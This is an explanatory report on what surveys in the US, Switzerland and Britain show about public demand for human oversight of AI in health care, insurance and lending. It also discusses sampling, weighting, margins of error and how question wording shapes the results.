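# Public demand for human oversight of AI in health care and banking: what surveys show about trust in automated service

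## What do surveys about AI in health care and banking measure?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Hospitals, insurers and banks now use AI for work that staff used to do, such as answering the phone, reading scans and scoring loan applications. Pollsters regularly ask the public how much of this work a person should still supervise, and they usually report that people accept AI more readily when a human checks it or is ready to take over. The reliability of that finding depends on which use of AI the pollster had in mind, how the question was worded and how the pollster found respondents.

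### Three uses of AI

The most visible use of AI in health care and banking is answering customers. A chatbot on a bank's website tells someone why a payment failed, or a voice system at a clinic books an appointment. Crosman (2026) discusses this use in *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?*

AI also helps staff with work that customers often don't see. First Internet Bank of Indiana, for example, uses AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks) in compliance reviews for government-backed small business loans. A review that took eight to ten hours now takes less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026).

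AI is also used in decisions about a person, such as a diagnosis, an insurance claim or a loan. A mistake in one of these is far more serious than a wrong answer about opening hours, and harder to put right. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can ask for a member of staff, but has to appeal if an insurer refuses a claim.

Polls often group different uses of AI together. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a Pew Research Center report (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), covers eight health care tasks, including scheduling, translating for patients, analysing scans, making diagnoses and deciding insurance claims. Pew asked about each task separately, so readers can distinguish views on one from views on another. That is harder with CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, where one item is AI "handling their finances". One respondent may picture a chatbot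 that reads out a balance, and another, software that moves their savings.

### Four levels of human control

For decisions about a person, the amount of human control can vary a good deal. Suppose Ana asks her bank for a $10,000 loan.

| Level of control | What happens to Ana's application |
|---|---|
| Human-only decision | A loan officer reads her credit history and decides. No AI takes part. |
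| AI advice to a human | Software estimates the chance that she will repay and recommends a refusal. The officer weighs this with everything else in the file and decides. |
| AI decision with human review | Software refuses the loan. An officer checks the refusal before the letter goes out and can overturn it. |
| Full automation | Software refuses the loan and sends the letter. Nobody at the bank looks at it. |

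Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, offered Swiss adults four answers very close to these, and one of their seven scenarios was a loan decided on credit history. The middle two levels are easy to confuse because the same officer may look at the same score in both. The difference is that the officer makes the decision under AI advice, while under human review a decision already exists and the officer needs a reason to undo it. An officer with 200 files to clear in a day can slide from making their own judgement to approving the AI's, even if the rules stay the same.

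Researchers often call AI advice to a human "human in the loop", and human supervision of a machine's own decisions "human on the loop". Baumann and colleagues merge the two in one of their charts because they consider them conceptually very similar. This makes the chart easier to read but hides whether the human or the machine makes the decision. The Pew report uses a coarser scale: AI alone, AI with a final human review, or no AI. A patient who wants the doctor to decide after considering the software's advice has no exact option and will probably choose "human review". Swiss and American percentages for human review therefore measure slightly different preferences.

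The four levels fit chatbots badly because no bank has a person read each reply before the customer does. Oversight of a chatbot is mostly escalation, which means transferring the customer to a human agent.

### Trust, comfort, acceptance, preference and behaviour

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often treat perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust as the same thing. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, but only about a tenth of the papers focused on it.

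Trust, comfort and acceptance are different things. Trust is a belief that a system, or the institution running it, will do its job properly. A patient may trust a diagnostic program mainly because they trust the hospital. Comfort is a feeling about a situation, and acceptance is a willingness to use something or let it happen. A stated preference is what a person says they would choose from several options, while observed behaviour is what they do when they face a real choice.

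Ana can answer questions about all five without contradicting herself:

- *Trust.* Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, from an American survey firm, includes a question on which tasks people would trust only to a human provider. Ana picks changes to her medicines.
- *Comfort.* In the June 2026 questionnaire of the Pew Research Center (2026), people who use chatbots for health reasons rate how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. Ana answers "not too comfortable". She is thinking about privacy, and accuracy does not come into it.
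- *Acceptance.* Baumann and colleagues asked how acceptable it would be if an AI system made a given decision, on a scale of five steps. For a loan, Ana says "rather acceptable", since her credit record is good.
- *Stated preference.* The same researchers asked for "the optimal way" to make the same decision. Ana chooses a human who takes advice from AI. She can put up with one arrangement and still like another better.
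- *Behaviour.* Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever use one to help understand lab results. Ana says yes, because her results arrived on a Friday evening and the clinic was shut until Monday.

A journalist could accurately quote Ana as an example of distrust, acceptance, demand for humans or enthusiastic use. This is why percentages from acceptance questions and preference questions are not competing estimates of the same thing.

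Even Ana's last answer is only her own report of what she does. Observing her behaviour would take records, such as a chatbot's logs or a bank's count of customers who asked for a human agent. Self-reports are especially weak when people can't see AI being used. Pew also asked people whether, to the best of their knowledge, any doctor had used AI in their care. Answers to that question can only cover uses that patients noticed or heard about. Without disclosure (telling a patient or customer that AI is being used), many would have no way of knowing.

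### Who answers the questions

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of US adults who take its surveys, comes close to this. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), Pew draws households at random from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, then invites the adult in each household with the next birthday and does not accept volunteers. Of the 3,488 people who answered in June 2026, 126 did so by telephone and the rest online.

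Random selection determines only who is invited, though. About 12% of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those who agreed were still active, and 86% of the people sampled for this survey completed it. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

People join an opt-in panel through advertisements, self-enrolment or websites that offer rewards, and the survey company fills quotas so that the sample has about the right mix of ages, sexes and other traits. Gallup warns against using such panels for groups whose answers are likely to depend on internet access, such as older people on low incomes. An opt-in poll about automated banking cannot include customers who never go online, and they may depend most on a branch or a phone line.

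Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by weighting. If graduates make up 60% of a sample but 40% of the population, each graduate counts as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half. Pew weights on age, education, race, party, religion, internet use and several other traits. Weighting needs a reliable population figure for each trait, and no census measures how much people distrust machines. If wary people avoid online surveys, weighting by age and education only partly corrects for their absence. The problem is worse for opt-in samples, because the weights must estimate each person's chance of taking part, which OPRE (2024), a US government research office, calls "unknown (and unknowable)".

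In 2021 Pew put the same questions to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, 29,937 adults in all, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points. Much of the error came from "bogus respondents", who say yes to almost anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, against 1% to 2% in the probability panels. Pew owns one of the panels it tested, but it applied the same weighting to all six samples, and the gap is large. In an opt-in poll with the question "Would you want a human to check?" and only yes or no as answers, several percentage points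 of the yes answers may therefore not reflect what respondents think.

### What the margin of error covers

Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe the margin of error as the "wiggle room" around a poll's result. It comes from the luck of the draw: another random sample would have contained other people. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the margin at the usual 95% level of confidence is

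1.96 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters normally quote it for *p* = 0.5, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) equal to 0.25. With 3,488 respondents, 0.25 divided by 3,488 is about 0.0000717. Its square root is 0.00847, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0166, or about 1.7 percentage points. If Pew drew 100 fresh samples, about 95 of the results would fall within that distance of the whole population's answer.

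Pew reports a margin of error of 1.8 points, which is larger than that of a simple random sample of the same size because Pew weights some respondents more than others. A simple random sample of roughly 3,000 would have the same margin, so weighting reduces precision as much as losing several hundred respondents would.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. For the 1,669 men in the survey, the formula gives 2.4 percentage points, while Pew reports 2.7. Pew reports 2.6 for women, so a gap between men and women has to reach nearly 4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Pew asked only a random half of the sample some questions, including one on which uses of AI a clinic should disclose. For those questions, the margin for all adults rises to about 2.5 points.

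This arithmetic assumes random selection, so it doesn't apply to opt-in polls, as the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, explains in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). Opt-in pollsters sometimes report a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same but depends on a statistical model whose assumptions may be hard to check. AAPOR (2016) allows such figures if the pollster describes the model in detail. Some polls combine random and opt-in recruitment. Verasight, for example, gives a margin of 3.3 points for 1,000 adults whom it recruited partly through random mailing and partly through online targeting.

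The margin of error is calculated only from the number of people interviewed and how their answers split, so it doesn't account for how the question was worded. If a pollster interviewed every adult in the country, sampling error would fall to zero, but a leading question would still bias the answers. "Should a person make the final decision on your loan?" and "Would you wait three more days so that a person could check your loan?" would probably draw quite different answers, and the margin wouldn't reflect the effect of the wording. It also doesn't account for a sponsor's interest. A company that sells automated service can choose the question that favors it, or publish only the more favorable result.

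Elections give some idea of the size of non-sampling errors, because polls can be compared with the actual vote. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites an analysis of 4,221 late-campaign polls that found a real margin of error of 6 to 7 points, about double the usual 3. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose that pollsters publish one figure covering both sampling and non-sampling error. Surveys of opinions about AI are harder to check because there is no official count to compare them with.

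### Which sources can support which claims

The first thing to look for in any poll is how the pollster found its respondents. AAPOR wants researchers to state whether they used a probability sample. If a report omits this, it is safest to assume they used an opt-in panel.

Public-interest pollsters such as Pew are the best source for how many people in a country give a certain answer. Pew takes no policy positions, gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts and publishes its questions and methods. Its surveys are less useful for explaining why people answer as they do, and they cannot show what those people would do at a bank counter.

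Academic surveys tend to have more specific questions. Baumann and colleagues asked the same respondents about seven decisions and repeated the questionnaire 17 months later, so their study is good for comparing views on loans with views on diagnoses and for tracking change. They recruited respondents by quota and weighted the results, so their percentages deserve more caution than those comparisons. Academic work is also slow. Their second round of interviews took place in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

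Consultancies and research agencies often survey executives. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) covers an FT Longitude study of 300 bankers in 31 countries, or about ten per country. The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the study. Such a study can show what some managers say they plan, but it isn't evidence of what customers want.

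Vendors have the most direct stake, and a dispute within the survey trade shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge their research. Prolific, a company that supplies online respondents, funded a study of whether chatbots were filling in surveys. The study flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 suppliers and about 16% from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that one outside researcher called the work rigorous. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had published a warning about the problem, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the answer and had not let outsiders test its detection tool. The result may well be right, but other researchers cannot yet check it. The same caution applies to a chatbot seller's poll on chatbots, although sellers and their clients have records of what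 customers did, which pollsters lack.

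## How much human oversight do people want in health care?

Most American adults accept AI in at least some parts of their health care, but they usually want a person to check its work. Few would let it work alone, even on routine tasks, and nearly half want it kept out of insurance decisions altogether. The best evidence comes from the survey Pew ran in June 2026 and published in two parts, in August and October.

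### Eight tasks, from translation to insurance claims

Pew asked about eight tasks, ranging from office work, such as taking notes and ordering prescription refills, to diagnoses and insurance claims. For each task, respondents could choose AI alone, AI with a final human review, or no AI.

Yam and colleagues report that only 12% of adults want no AI involved in translating for a patient. While 26% are open to AI translating entirely on its own, twice as many (52%) are open to it if a human does a final review. Wanting a review is sensible because a mistranslated allergy can do as much harm as a misread scan, and a patient who needs a translation is unlikely to notice the mistake.

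Adults were least receptive to AI in decisions on insurance claims. Some 46% want it to play no role, and just 5% would let it decide alone. By estimate, more than a third would accept AI deciding claims under human review, and roughly one in ten have no clear view. These estimates come from the share of each ethnic group that accepts some role for AI in claims: 65% of Asian adults, 45% of Hispanic adults, 40% of White adults and 39% of Black adults. Weighted by population, that is a little over 40% of all adults, including the 5% who would let AI decide alone.

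Americans are split almost evenly on whether AI should have any role in insurance claims. Among those open to it, close to nine in ten want a human reviewer, compared with two-thirds of those open to AI translation.

The other six tasks fall between these two. Solid majorities are open to AI scheduling appointments, and about half or more would let it analyse scans or explain test results under human review. Fewer are open to AI making diagnoses, and very few want it to do so alone.

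Oddly, the most popular answer for scheduling was also AI with a final human review. Taken literally, this means a receptionist would check every appointment the software books, which would save the clinic very little work. Some respondents may want this, but others probably chose the middle option because it sounded prudent and they gave up nothing by choosing it. Pew's question didn't mention any downside to human review, so the figures are weak evidence of how much people would give up for it.

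### Comfort with AI in one's own diagnosis

Pew asked Americans whether they were open to AI translating or scheduling, but CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* (2026) described most of them as "comfortable" with it, which is a stronger commitment. When Pew asked how people would feel if their own doctor used AI for more serious tasks, like diagnoses and treatments, 60% said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable, and 10% weren't sure.

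The breakdown below comes from Pasquini (2026), in *Appendix*, the tables that accompany the October report.

| Group | Uncomfortable | Comfortable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Men | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Women | 65% | 24% | 10% |
| Ages 18–29 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| Ages 30–49 | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| Ages 50–64 | 55% | 34% | 10% |
| Ages 65 and over | 57% | 34% | 9% |
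| White | 59% | 31% | 9% |
| Black | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 64% | 24% | 11% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Postgraduate degree | 53% | 41% | 6% |

In every group in the table, including people with postgraduate degrees, more than half are uncomfortable. The 12-point gap between men and women is about three times what chance could easily produce in a sample of this size.

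Income divides people more sharply than sex or age. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a local news report on the survey, reports that 43% of higher-income adults are comfortable, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. The same divide appears across the eight tasks. For instance, 86% of higher-income adults are open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Refills are among the most routine medical tasks, so the seriousness of the task can't fully explain the gap.

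### What people expect AI to do to health care

Americans are about evenly divided on whether AI will improve or worsen patients' health. Yam and colleagues found that 37% expect using AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment to lead to better health outcomes, 36% expect worse outcomes and 26% expect little difference. Views also differ by income, with upper-income adults expecting better outcomes by 55% to 26% and lower-income adults expecting worse ones by 41% to 25%.

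People are much more pessimistic about privacy and about their relationship with their doctor. Fifty-one percent think AI will make the privacy of health information worse, and 8% think it will improve it. For relationships between patients and providers, the figures are 47% and 10%. Access to care is the only area where optimists clearly outnumber pessimists, by 31% to 20%. On costs, 26% expect AI to make things worse and 19% expect it to help. On questions like these, 22% to 32% of respondents were unsure, so many of these views are probably not firmly held.

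Human review would do little to address privacy concerns. A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis may catch a mistake, but by then the software has already processed the patient's records. Someone whose main concern is privacy could reasonably object to AI in their care even if a clinician supervises it carefully.

Confidence also depends on who is using the AI. At least half of adults have little or no confidence in how insurance companies, AI companies or the government will handle AI in health care. Confidence in doctors is higher, with 26% of adults reporting high confidence, 34% some, and 25% little or none.

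### Has opinion hardened since 2022?

Daily Briefing's *Most Americans feel 'significant discomfort' with AI* (2023) reports that Pew asked 11,004 adults a similar question about comfort between December 12 and 18, 2022. ChatGPT had been released about two weeks earlier. According to IT-Online, 60% were uncomfortable and 39% were comfortable. In the 2026 figures, discomfort is unchanged and comfort is nine points lower.

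That drop isn't reliable evidence of a trend. The two answers from 2022 add up to 99%, while 10% of people answered "not sure" in 2026. Pew seems to have added that option between the two surveys, so some people who would have said they were comfortable in 2022 may now be choosing it.

If the unsure 10% in 2026 had been forced to pick a side and had split evenly, the result would have been 65% uncomfortable and 35% comfortable. If they had split two to one toward discomfort, as the other respondents did, it would have been about 67% to 33%. Comfort would have matched its 2022 level only if nine in ten of them had said they were comfortable. Discomfort therefore probably rose, but any estimate of how much depends on a guess about how the unsure respondents would have answered.

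The wording may also have changed. The 2022 report was titled *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*, while the 2026 tables describe a doctor who "used" AI. "Relying on" suggests that the doctor has handed over some judgement, so a change to "used" should have made people more comfortable, if it had any effect.

Pew's question about health outcomes allows a better comparison, because the three main answers add up to 98% or 99% in both years. In 2022, 38% expected better outcomes, 33% worse and 27% no real difference, as Healthcare Dive reported. The share expecting worse outcomes has since risen by three points, only slightly more than sampling error could produce. Pew describes opinion on this question as largely unchanged.

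But the national average hides large shifts in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%. It also rose by 11 percentage points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose by eight points, to 42%.

The age pattern has reversed. Healthcare Dive listed younger people among those most open to AI in 2022, but by 2026 adults under 30 were the least comfortable age group. These figures give hospitals no reason to expect resistance to fade as younger patients replace older ones.

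A second series of polls shows a clearer fall. The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center commissioned a national survey in 2024 and repeated it in January 2026. SSRS, which ran the 2026 survey, reports that the share of adults open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% to 42%. The share who believe AI can make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%.

Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 3.1 points for a simple random sample. The margin for the *difference* between two such polls is larger, because either one could be off:

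√(3.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

Weighting would widen this somewhat, but a ten-point fall is too large to attribute to chance. The 2026 survey also used a probability sample.

Pew's and Ohio State's results could both be right, because the surveys cover different periods. Pew's two surveys are from late 2022 and mid-2026, and Ohio State's are from August 2024 and January 2026. If opinion of AI improved until 2024 and then worsened, Pew's surveys would show little change and Ohio State's would show a drop. The questions also differ, and "part of their care" could cover anything from a booking system to a surgical robot.

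The 2024 Ohio State poll suggests that people react differently to specific tasks than to AI in general. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Americans view AI's role in healthcare*, 70% were comfortable with AI taking notes during appointments, but only 52% were open to AI in their care generally. The poll also found that 71% wanted AI to shorten waiting times, but this figure deserves less weight because few people would turn down a shorter wait and the item, as reported, mentions no drawback.

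### Being told, and having a say

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026), the August part of Pew's results, reports that 72% of adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them when it is using AI in their care. Another 7% think it not too important or not at all important. These answers come from the same 3,488 people in the same week as the October findings, so they add detail to those findings but don't independently confirm them.

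Pew also asked half the sample, 1,737 people, whether a provider should tell them about AI in each of six tasks.

| Task done by AI | Should tell the patient | Need not | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
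| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

People's desire to be told about AI follows much the same order as their desire for human oversight, with medical judgements at the top and office work at the bottom. Wanting to know about AI doesn't mean objecting to it. Solid majorities are happy for AI to schedule appointments, but 56% still want the clinic to mention it.

Ethnic differences also show that a clinic can't infer which patients distrust AI from which patients want to be told about it. According to Pew Research Center's *White adults are more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to say*, 86% of White adults want to be told if AI makes a diagnosis, as do 83% of Asian adults, 72% of Hispanic adults and 64% of Black adults. White and Asian adults differ by only 3 points here, but they were 25 points apart on whether AI should have any role in insurance claims. Black adults were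 about as unenthusiastic as White adults about AI in claims, but they are much less likely to want disclosure of an AI diagnosis.

Views on disclosure vary less with age than comfort with AI does. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that 76% of people 65 and over call disclosure highly important, compared with 68% of those aged 18 to 29, even though the youngest adults are the least comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis. The article also notes that the medical profession has no widely adopted norm on when or how to disclose AI use. Some health systems have made their own rules, such as UC San Diego Health, which began labelling AI-assisted messages to patients in 2025.

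In a Pew survey, 63% of adults said they would like more say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, while only 21% were comfortable with the say they have. About half (53%) said they have little or no say. White adults were the most likely to report this, at 60%, compared with 40% to 43% of Black, Hispanic and Asian adults.

Most people answering these questions didn't know of any use of AI in their own care. Yam and colleagues found that 16% believe a provider has used AI in their care, 37% believe none has and 46% don't know. About a fifth of the 16%, or between 3% and 4% of all adults, say they understand extremely or very well how the provider used it. The rest are describing what they would want from a technology they have never knowingly encountered, or whose use in their care they didn't understand well.

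A clinician's review also doesn't give patients a say in whether AI is used. Suppose software marks a shadow on Ana's chest scan and a radiologist agrees. Ana has the oversight that most people ask for, because a human has checked the AI's work, but nobody has asked her whether she wanted software to read the scan. A hospital could have a human review every AI output and still leave the 63% dissatisfied.

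### Do people reject AI, or AI without a clinician?

Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, concludes from Pew's October results that patients aren't comfortable with AI making diagnoses or deciding claims, even with a human in the loop. On claims, 46% want no AI at all, which supports this conclusion but is slightly short of a majority. The evidence on diagnosis is weaker, because Pew's comfort question mentions the patient's own doctor without specifying what that doctor does. Respondents who say they are uncomfortable may be picturing a doctor who weighs the software's suggestion against everything else in the file, or one who reads the answer off a screen. Only those picturing the first doctor would be rejecting AI under proper human oversight.

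People respond more favorably to AI in health care when survey questions specify how AI and physicians would divide the work. Busch and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. Of these patients, 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to work together, with physicians making the decision, while 6.6% wanted physicians alone and 4.4% wanted AI alone.

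Those percentages don't represent patients worldwide, because Busch and colleagues surveyed patients who were within reach (a convenience sample) instead of drawing them at random. About half came from radiology, which adopted AI early and where patients often never meet the doctor who reads their scan. These patients may be more willing than others to accept software in that role. Still, patients who chose AI under a physician's control outnumbered those who chose physicians alone by 11 to one, so the choice of departments would have to distort the result enormously to reverse it.

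A survey by Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, found a weaker version of the same pattern. The firm asked 13,353 consumers in several parts of the world how they would like help with health tasks. EMARKETER's *Consumers value AI for health info, but prefer human guidance* reports that for scheduling and other administration, 46% chose a mix of AI and human support, 32% chose humans only and 12% chose AI alone. For summarising a doctor's visit, 45% chose the mix and 37% chose humans only. The human-only shares are much higher than in the hospital study, even though the tasks are less serious. This may be because a "mix" of support doesn't specify who is in charge, whereas Busch and colleagues explicitly put the physician in charge. The consultancy also advises companies on adopting AI, which is a reason for some caution about its results.

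People seem most protective of the human role in decisions about medication. In Verasight's survey of May 2026, 62.9% of adults said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Majorities also wanted humans to provide emotional support and decide whether a medicine is necessary. Yet Pew found that most people, including most of those with lower incomes, are open to AI ordering a refill. These findings are consistent if people distinguish between repeating a doctor's decision and making a new one. People who trust only a human to change a dose may also accept that human consulting software first, so the 62.9% don't necessarily oppose the use of AI in prescribing.

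The evidence suggests that most people object to AI doing medical work without a clinician, and that a smaller group objects to any use of AI in that work. The size of the smaller group varies widely with the task and the question. It was 12% for translation in Pew's survey and 6.6% in the hospital study, and it is probably larger for diagnosis among the general public.

For insurance claims, by contrast, nearly half of Americans still oppose AI even with a human reviewer. Pew's question didn't specify who the reviewer would be. In a hospital, people can assume it is the doctor or nurse treating them. A claims reviewer normally works for the insurer or on its behalf, and at least half of adults have little or no confidence in how insurers will handle AI.

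## Do people want as much human involvement in banking as in health care?

People want somewhat less human control over loans and insurance premiums than over medical decisions, even though they see more good in medical AI than in AI that assesses borrowers. The differences within each sector are often larger than the difference between the two. For example, British adults rate AI that checks scans for cancer far above AI that assesses borrowers, but they rate mental health chatbots below both.

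The most useful surveys ask the same people about both health care and banking. When separate polls cover each sector, the results may differ because of the wording, the year or the sample, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the sector.

### Loans, premiums, diagnoses and therapy in Switzerland

Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023 about seven decisions. The two financial decisions were whether to give someone a loan, based on credit history, and how much to charge for liability insurance, based on past claims. The two medical decisions were making a diagnosis from a patient's data and stopping a patient's therapy. The other three were choosing job applicants to interview, releasing prisoners and spotting fake news.

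To compare the decisions, the researchers scored the four levels of human control from 1 to 4: 1 for full automation, 2 for an AI decision with human review, 3 for AI advice to a human, and 4 for a human-only decision. The average score for loans rose from 2.55 in 2022 to 2.81 in 2023, and the average for insurance premiums rose from 2.33 to 2.58. The 2022 average for loans was about midway between an AI decision with human review and AI advice to a human, while the 2023 average was much closer to AI advice to a human.

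The answers for all seven decisions combined were as follows.

| Preferred way to decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decision with human review | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI advice to a human | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human-only decision | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The average score implied by these shares rose from about 2.72 in 2022 to 2.86 in 2023. Loans scored well below the average in 2022 and just below it in 2023. Desired control over loans and premiums rose by about a quarter of a point, nearly twice as much as for the seven decisions overall.

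Even so, people wanted more human control over the medical decisions. Diagnosis, ending therapy, hiring and releasing prisoners had the four highest scores. Baumann and colleagues say that about 40% of people wanted a human-only decision in these four cases in 2023, but the national figure for diagnosis was probably below 30.9%, the share among respondents with the least education, who were the most wary of AI. The 25.5% average also implies that few people wanted human-only decisions in the remaining three cases. Very roughly, one person in ten wanted AI kept out of decisions about loans, premiums and fake news, with loans likely above that and fake news below it.

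Respondents reacted most strongly to the use of AI in ending therapy, which only about 3% found acceptable without human oversight. On a separate five-point acceptance scale, where 3 is neutral, the average for ending therapy fell from 2.20 to 2.07 among men and from 2.13 to 1.83 among women. Diagnosis scored higher, at 2.80 for men and 2.32 for women in 2023, but still below neutral.

### Who is wary of AI in which sector

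Women seem warier than men of AI in some decisions but not others. In 2023 they rated AI diagnosis about half a point lower than men did, which fits the gap Pew found among American patients. For loans, the difference between men and women was 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Between the two waves, women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios, while men's fell significantly only for loans.

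Attitudes differ by education in both sectors. In 2023, people with no more than basic vocational training rated AI loan decisions 0.53 points lower than university graduates did, and AI diagnoses 0.49 points lower. In 2022, both gaps were about half that size or slightly more. The less educated group also wanted more human control than graduates did, by 0.36 points for loans and 0.23 for diagnosis. But graduates wanted human control over ending treatment almost as much as the less educated group, with a gap of only 0.07 points.

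A bank that pilots an AI lending system with well-educated, urban customers could therefore overestimate support for it among its customers as a whole. A hospital that surveys mostly men about AI could make the same mistake with its patients.

### What caused the Swiss change?

ChatGPT came out between the two survey waves, and the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled. Baumann and colleagues suggest that reports of chatbots making things up and of bias in AI systems made people more sceptical. This explanation is plausible, but two surveys can show only that opinion changed, and the researchers say their study doesn't establish why.

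The share who wanted a human-only decision on ending therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. ChatGPT reached both groups at the same time, so its arrival can't explain the difference on its own. Newspapers and broadcasters in the two languages may have covered AI differently, though nobody has checked this systematically.

Another possible explanation for the loan results is the collapse of Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, in March 2023, between the survey waves. It might have made people trust a bank's software less, or its staff less.

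The fieldwork is also more than three years old. In the second wave, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, but only 15% used it regularly. The Swiss figures are good evidence that people treat loans and therapy differently, but they don't reliably show how many Swiss adults would want a human involved today.

### Cancer scans and loan checks in Britain

A more recent survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), asked 3,513 UK adults about eight uses of AI, including assessing the risk of cancer from a scan and assessing whether someone will repay a loan. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, produced it with the Alan Turing Institute.

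The research agency NatCen carried out the fieldwork for *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* from late October to late November 2024. It drew a probability sample from its own panel and interviewed 222 people by telephone. Of the panel members it invited, 62% took part, but this rate does not account for people who had declined to join the panel.

About 86% of respondents thought AI would be beneficial in assessing cancer risk. The researchers also subtracted each person's level of concern about a use of AI from the level of benefit they saw in it, giving a score between −3 and +3. Someone who called a use "very beneficial" and was "fairly concerned" about it scored +1. Cancer risk scored 1.34, the highest of the eight uses, and loan risk scored just above zero.

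*BSA 42* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, splits the same respondents by political outlook. The most left-wing third gave AI loan assessment a score of −0.1, and the most right-wing third gave it 0.4. For cancer risk, the scores were 1.3 and 1.4. Both groups supported using AI to assess cancer risk, but they disagreed about using it to assess loans. Across all eight uses, the two groups saw similar benefits and differed mainly because the left-wing group was more concerned.

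Respondents could also tick particular benefits and concerns. These are the ones that appeared, in nearly the same words, for both uses:

| Statement about AI | Cancer risk | Loan risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefits* | | |
| Reduces human error | 64% | 41% |
| More accurate than professionals | 46% | 30% |
| Reduces discrimination | 32% | 44% |
| Makes personal information more secure | 9% | 9% |
| *Concerns* | | |
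| Professionals will rely on it too heavily | 64% | 57% |
| Hard to know who is responsible for a mistake | 50% | 48% |
| Hard to understand how it reaches decisions | 41% | 54% |
| Could share personal information with third parties | 37% | 47% |
| Unreliable and causes delays | 26% | 23% |
| Makes personal information less secure | 25% | 36% |
| Less accurate than professionals | 23% | 25% |
| Increases discrimination | 21% | 16% |

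The share of people who expected AI to be less accurate than a human was almost the same for doctors and bankers, so fear of errors doesn't explain why people like loan software less than medical AI. They see fewer advantages in loan software and worry more about secrecy and where their data will go.

The most common concern about loan software, chosen by 59%, was that it would be less able than bank staff to consider individual circumstances. The list of concerns about cancer software didn't include this option, so we can't tell whether people worry about it less in medicine. But far more people thought AI would make lending less discriminatory (44%) than more discriminatory (16%). Many people seem to want a human to consider their circumstances, but also suspect that the human may be prejudiced.

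Only 24% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess loan risk, although lenders already use it. Those who had heard of it saw a better balance of benefits and concerns, even after the researchers allowed for age, income, education and several other traits. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who already like technology may read more about it.

### Has British opinion changed?

The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), which covered the first round of this survey in 2022/23, reported broadly positive views of most uses of AI, particularly in health, science and security. Two years later, the share of people who saw benefits had hardly changed, but concern had risen. The score for cancer risk fell from 1.58 to 1.34, and the score for loan risk also fell.

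The two rounds aren't perfectly comparable. The second added Northern Ireland and deliberately included more people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds. Weighting should correct for most of this, but the Ada Lovelace Institute treats changes in the results only as indications of a trend.

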